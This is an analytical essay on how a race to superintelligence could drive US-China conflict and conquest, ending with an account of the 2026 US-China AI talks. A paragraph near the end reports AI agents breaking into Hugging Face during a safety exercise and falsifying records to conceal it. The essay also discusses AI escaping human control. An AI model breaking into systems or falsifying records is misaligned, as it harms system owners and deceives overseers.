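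The same fear gives much less reason for conquest. Inspectors or monitoring systems could stop forbidden research without replacing a country's government or taking its land. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a bargain of this kind once it is clearly going to win the AI race. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks they would agree because they would have no better option, and that the offer could avert a last-minute attack on American AI projects. But once such an attack could no longer succeed, the United States would have less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

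A democracy would face these dangers as much as an autocracy, and its voters might well support forced inspections. Just over half of the Americans Tomz and Weeks surveyed even supported attacking an autocracy's nuclear programme. Secrecy could also keep voters and legislators out of the decision. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race would require a government to develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. Legislators might then not learn what the programme could do until after the government had decided how to use it.

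### Fighting without soldiers

If machines did the fighting, a government could go to war without asking its citizens to risk their lives. The surveys described earlier suggest that voters would then have less reason to approve of mass killing, but also less reason to oppose an attack that killed few people. Machines might make such attacks easier, because soldiers may shoot early out of fear, while a state could have its robots hold fire until a target was confirmed, even if some robots were lost as a result. People in weak countries might therefore be more likely to survive a war but also more likely to lose their independence.

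Soldiers can also turn on their own government, as Portuguese officers did in 1974. Aschenbrenner expects that a dictator could program robotic soldiers and police to be perfectly obedient and would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, similarly argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that AI may remove that need.

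Both arguments concern dictatorships, but an elected leader whose army obeyed them without question would have the same freedom. The change could matter more in a democracy, because more checks limit its leader to begin with.

Engineers could also design the machines to refuse some orders. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Such machines might restrain a leader more reliably than human troops, who have often obeyed cruel orders. But constitutions mainly protect a country's own people, so a machine that followed one could still attack foreigners when the law allowed it.

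### Needing fewer taxpayers and foreign workers

Governments also depend on their citizens' work and taxes, which gives even unpopular rulers a reason to listen to them. If automated factories and data centres supplied 90% of a government's income, a tax strike by every citizen would cut that income by only a tenth. An elected government could then depend on a smaller winning coalition without changing the constitution. Citizens could still vote it out, but they would have little leverage if it ignored the result.

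The effect on foreigners is harder to predict, because a state that doesn't need their labour has less reason to rule them but also less reason to keep them friendly. The table applies the earlier Vietnam test, in which ruling a country is worthwhile only if v − g > t, using invented numbers for the effects of automation.

| | Benefit of ruling (v) | Cost of control (g) | Net benefit of ruling (v − g) | Benefit of independence (t) | Better choice |
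|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers and workers | 5 | 8 | −3 | 3 | Independence |
| Robot soldiers, human workers | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Ruling |
| Robot soldiers and workers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Independence |

In this example, a country is in danger when robots can police it but cannot yet replace its workers. Once robots can replace them, the dominant state gains slightly more by leaving the country alone. That protection is weak, because a mineral deposit or a small security worry could outweigh the gain.

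Foreign workers might also be valuable enough as trading partners to make conquest unattractive. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which America has abundant AI for cognitive work but only a minority of the world's factories and manual workers. American AI systems would instruct German workers in German factories. If several American companies competed to sell these services, German firms might keep most of the gains. That would raise t in the table and could make independence the better choice even in the second row.

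### Dominance without attack

A state might also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. Forethought's paper considers what would happen if AI automated both mental and physical work. A country could then keep using its output to build machines that produce more output. The paper notes that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate that much. But if it did, larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones, and the gap between them would widen.

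The paper represents this growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is time in years, and k determines how strongly size affects growth. Suppose a leading country produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.001. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the rest of the world at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
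|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In the formula, output becomes infinite soon afterwards, so no real economy could follow it for long. If both sides had grown at the same constant rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%. The other countries in the example end up nearly three times as rich as when they started, but almost irrelevant to the balance of power.

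Several things could prevent this. Countries that trade with one another grow as a group, so a leader with less than half of world output could fall behind the rest. The United States now produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution might raise that share to around 70%, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A leader that cut off trade would also suffer a temporary loss, because no country makes everything it needs, but it might accept a few bad weeks or months in return for lasting dominance.

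The most serious obstacle is copying. Others can learn from a product without repeating the research behind it, and companies want to sell their products abroad. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales and guard its technology closely. Forethought doubts the government would do this to friendly democracies, because competing companies would resist and many Americans would object to making everyone poorer for the sake of dominance. It sees two main ways these obstacles might be overcome. The United States and its allies might agree to shut out authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do by restricting exports of AI chips, or a small group might seize power in the United States and control trade itself.

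A state's political system could matter even if the state never uses force. A government that could order its companies to keep technology at home would find it easier to outgrow the rest of the world than one that had to persuade them. But domestic opposition to such a policy protects foreigners only if it lasts, and it protects friends better than enemies. This argument is speculative because no country has yet faced the choice.

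The dominant actor might be a company rather than a state. Forethought judges it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need both a monopoly on the best AI and machines that could build copies of themselves very quickly. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Unless the government stepped in, the company's leadership might then matter more to how others were treated than its country's political system.

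### A lead that never fades

Most empires had reason to fear revenge if they weakened, as the Athenians did after Melos. A state with a permanent lead would not have that fear, so it would have one less reason for restraint, but it would also have no motive for preventive war.

The danger may be greater while the leader is still trying to make its advantage permanent than after it has succeeded. Forethought expects technological progress to slow eventually, which would let other countries catch up. The leader could stay ahead by claiming resources in space before they did. Space offers far more energy than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it could keep that share after its technological lead disappeared. It would not have to attack anyone, although other countries might foresee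 the result and use force to prevent it.

A permanent advantage would also weaken elections as a check. The Athenian assembly could regret its decision about Mytilene and send a second ship to reverse it. A government elected for four years might claim most of the solar system or disarm every rival, and later governments might be unable to reverse the results. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy partly because he does not know which values are right and trusts its ability to correct errors. That is a good reason to fear a permanent dictatorship, but a permanently dominant democracy would let only its own citizens correct its errors, and everyone else would depend on how those citizens voted.

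### The case for an American lead

Many people conclude that a democracy should win the race to build advanced AI. Aschenbrenner bases his argument on China's political system and its record. He cites the mass deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of freedom in Hong Kong, and threats to take Taiwan by force. He admits he does not know the Communist Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone if it had superintelligence. But he thinks the history of similar dictatorships makes it too risky to rely on that.

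Most of this record concerns people under Chinese rule. It is still relevant because it shows how the government has treated people who could not resist it, and a dominant state's dealings with other countries would be closer to that than to China's past dealings with strong foreign powers. American treatment of Native nations is relevant for the same reason. But many of the people responsible for these events are long dead, and neither record shows how much each country's present institutions would restrain it.

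Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, even when well established. But a secure Communist Party might repress people less, because it would no longer fear losing power, and it might allow criticism that could not threaten it. Even if people were free to criticise the government, they would still depend on its goodwill, because nobody could remove it.

Other supporters of an American lead think more about the distant future. They expect a society that tolerates many beliefs to recognise its moral mistakes sooner, much as people have come to give more weight to the interests of women, minorities and animals. They see Taiwan as evidence that the problem is the Communist Party's system of government and not Chinese culture, because it shares much of that culture and became a liberal democracy. These are reasons to care who shapes the future, but they don't show that a dominant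 democracy would let other countries choose a different future.

Anthropic argues more narrowly that the political systems where the best AI is built will shape the rules for using it, and that democratically elected governments should set those rules. It thinks stricter limits on China's access to American chips and models could help give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also supports talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

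The lead Anthropic wants may seem much less modest to China's government. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies should seek "robust military superiority" and might achieve an "eternal 1991", a phrase that recalls America's position as the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* cites these words as a reason for China and Russia to fear for their security. China could therefore see a large lead as a reason to resist, even though Anthropic hopes it would help the talks.

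### Doubts about relying on democracy

The political scientists and AI researchers who reject a race make two main objections. One is that even the winner's allies would have no recourse against it. A small country that helped the United States win would give up its means of protecting itself, because the United States would no longer need its help. But someone who trusted American democracy could accept this and still prefer an American victory.

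The other objection, from *The Manhattan Trap*, is that American democracy might not survive the power that a superintelligence would give its controllers at home. The few people in charge, whether in a company or in the government, could stage a coup much more easily. If they did, the United States would lose the democracy it had raced to protect from China. The paper suggests that the best possible result might then be "enlightened despotism".

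This argument does not prove that democracies and autocracies would treat others alike, because it predicts that one might turn into the other, which would matter little if regime type had no effect. The paper adopts defensive realism only to show that supporters of a race contradict themselves, so it offers no evidence that states behave as that theory describes.

*The three main doctrines* also notes that it is unclear whether the winner of a race could remain stable at home. The winner's constitution on the day it wins may therefore be a poor guide to who will control its AI a few years later. Other countries would need to look at who can give the AI orders and whether courts, legislators or voters can overrule those people.

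### Why China would distrust American promises

The United States could try to reassure China before gaining a decisive advantage, but Delaney thinks China would still have good reason to be afraid. Washington has sometimes tried to replace governments that it thought threatened its main interests, and China could not stop it from doing so again if the United States had that advantage. Governments usually care more about their own survival than almost anything else, so China might take large risks to prevent that outcome.

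Delaney examines this danger while assessing the theory of "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. On their theory, states will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, and the threat of sabotage will keep everyone from trying. Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and assigns each a rough probability:

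- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Each of the last two figures assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying all three gives the overall probability, about 25%. These figures are Delaney's judgements, but they imply that a failed promise could have serious consequences well before anyone gains a decisive advantage. China might begin with cyberattacks and cable cutting, then move to missile strikes if the project continued. The United States might retaliate, and the dispute could become a war between nuclear powers.

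Delaney offers two reasons why China might be less afraid. First, an American attack might do the United States more harm than good. Second, the United States could give its AI rules that make it refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a replacement without those rules. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such strict rules. Weaker ones might not convince anyone, because the usual ways of holding a country to a promise would no longer work.

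Delaney adds that similar reasoning would apply if China led and Americans had to decide whether to believe a Chinese promise. This supports the view that the fear comes largely from being behind, although the United States might fear a Communist government more than China fears an elected one.

### AI that refuses to crush weaker countries

The proposal to build a superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries develops this idea. Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would first use their importance to the United States to secure equal access to its best AI for their companies and armed forces. If the United States still pulled far ahead, they would demand that its superintelligence never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

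Americans might give up little by agreeing to the middle powers' demand. They could still become as rich as they liked and defend themselves, and most do not want to conquer Britain or Japan. In return, other countries would cooperate and have less reason to sabotage American data centres or threaten nuclear war. The middle powers would have to make their demand early, while the United States still needed their chips, factories and diplomatic support. Their main alternative would be to help China.

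However, a government could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, or send its army to destroy the data centres. To make the promise permanent, the United States would have to give up the power to do any of these things, which would in effect hand lasting military and political control to an AI. Voters might reasonably refuse, since an error in the AI's design would then be permanent too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself come to rule the international system.

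Foreign inspectors would also struggle to verify the promise. They would have to confirm which system the government was using, whether it would keep the restriction under pressure, and whether a second system existed elsewhere. Even then, they would have to judge whether the AI could defeat the people trying to change it, which would depend more on predicting the outcome of a conflict than on testing the system.

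Recent accidents give reasons for caution about even much weaker systems, such as AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying records. Developers who cannot reliably control such systems would find it hard to guarantee how a superintelligence would behave decades later.

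The wording of the restriction also matters. A ban on attacks would still let the United States outgrow everyone else, withhold vital technology or dictate terms of trade, while a ban on all pressure would prevent ordinary diplomacy. The United States would probably also want an exception for self-defence, which a government can interpret very broadly, as the American proposal of 1947 to redefine aggression would have done. An AI with a similar rule might treat a foreign research laboratory as an attack.

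An imperfect restriction could still help. In the earlier example, a state heading for near-total dominance could credibly offer its rival only 1.18, but the rival expected 3.5 from fighting immediately. Suppose the rising state builds an AI that will give the rival half of all future benefits, worth 4.5 today, if the restriction holds. If it fails, the rival will receive only the 0.18 that it would have expected anyway. Including this year's benefit of 1, the rival prefers peace if

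1 + 4.5r + 0.18(1 − r) > 3.5

where r is the probability that the restriction will hold. The answer is about 54%. A restriction that was more likely than not to last could therefore prevent this particular war. A government that considered the loss of its independence worse than any ordinary loss would demand a much higher probability.

The United States could also transfer control gradually, giving the AI more responsibility as people learned whether they could trust it. This would let both sides correct early mistakes. But the restriction would be easiest to remove at the beginning, when other countries had the most bargaining power. If the United States stopped halfway, they would have less power to object.

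### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. In late September, the White House announced that a new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would discuss AI's risks and benefits and create a channel for reporting incidents. Washington called the subject "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while Beijing called it AI.

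The channel is meant for accidents and attacks that could lead to a crisis. Experts who spoke to VOA gave examples such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computer systems or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Quick warnings could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would reduce the risk of a war neither wanted.

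US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The newspaper also reported that the two presidents would probably meet again in December. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

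Shared testing methods might eventually help inspectors verify a restriction on military AI. But the subjects announced so far do not include how the winner of a race would treat the loser, or how the United States or China could make a promise about that treatment binding. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relations. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
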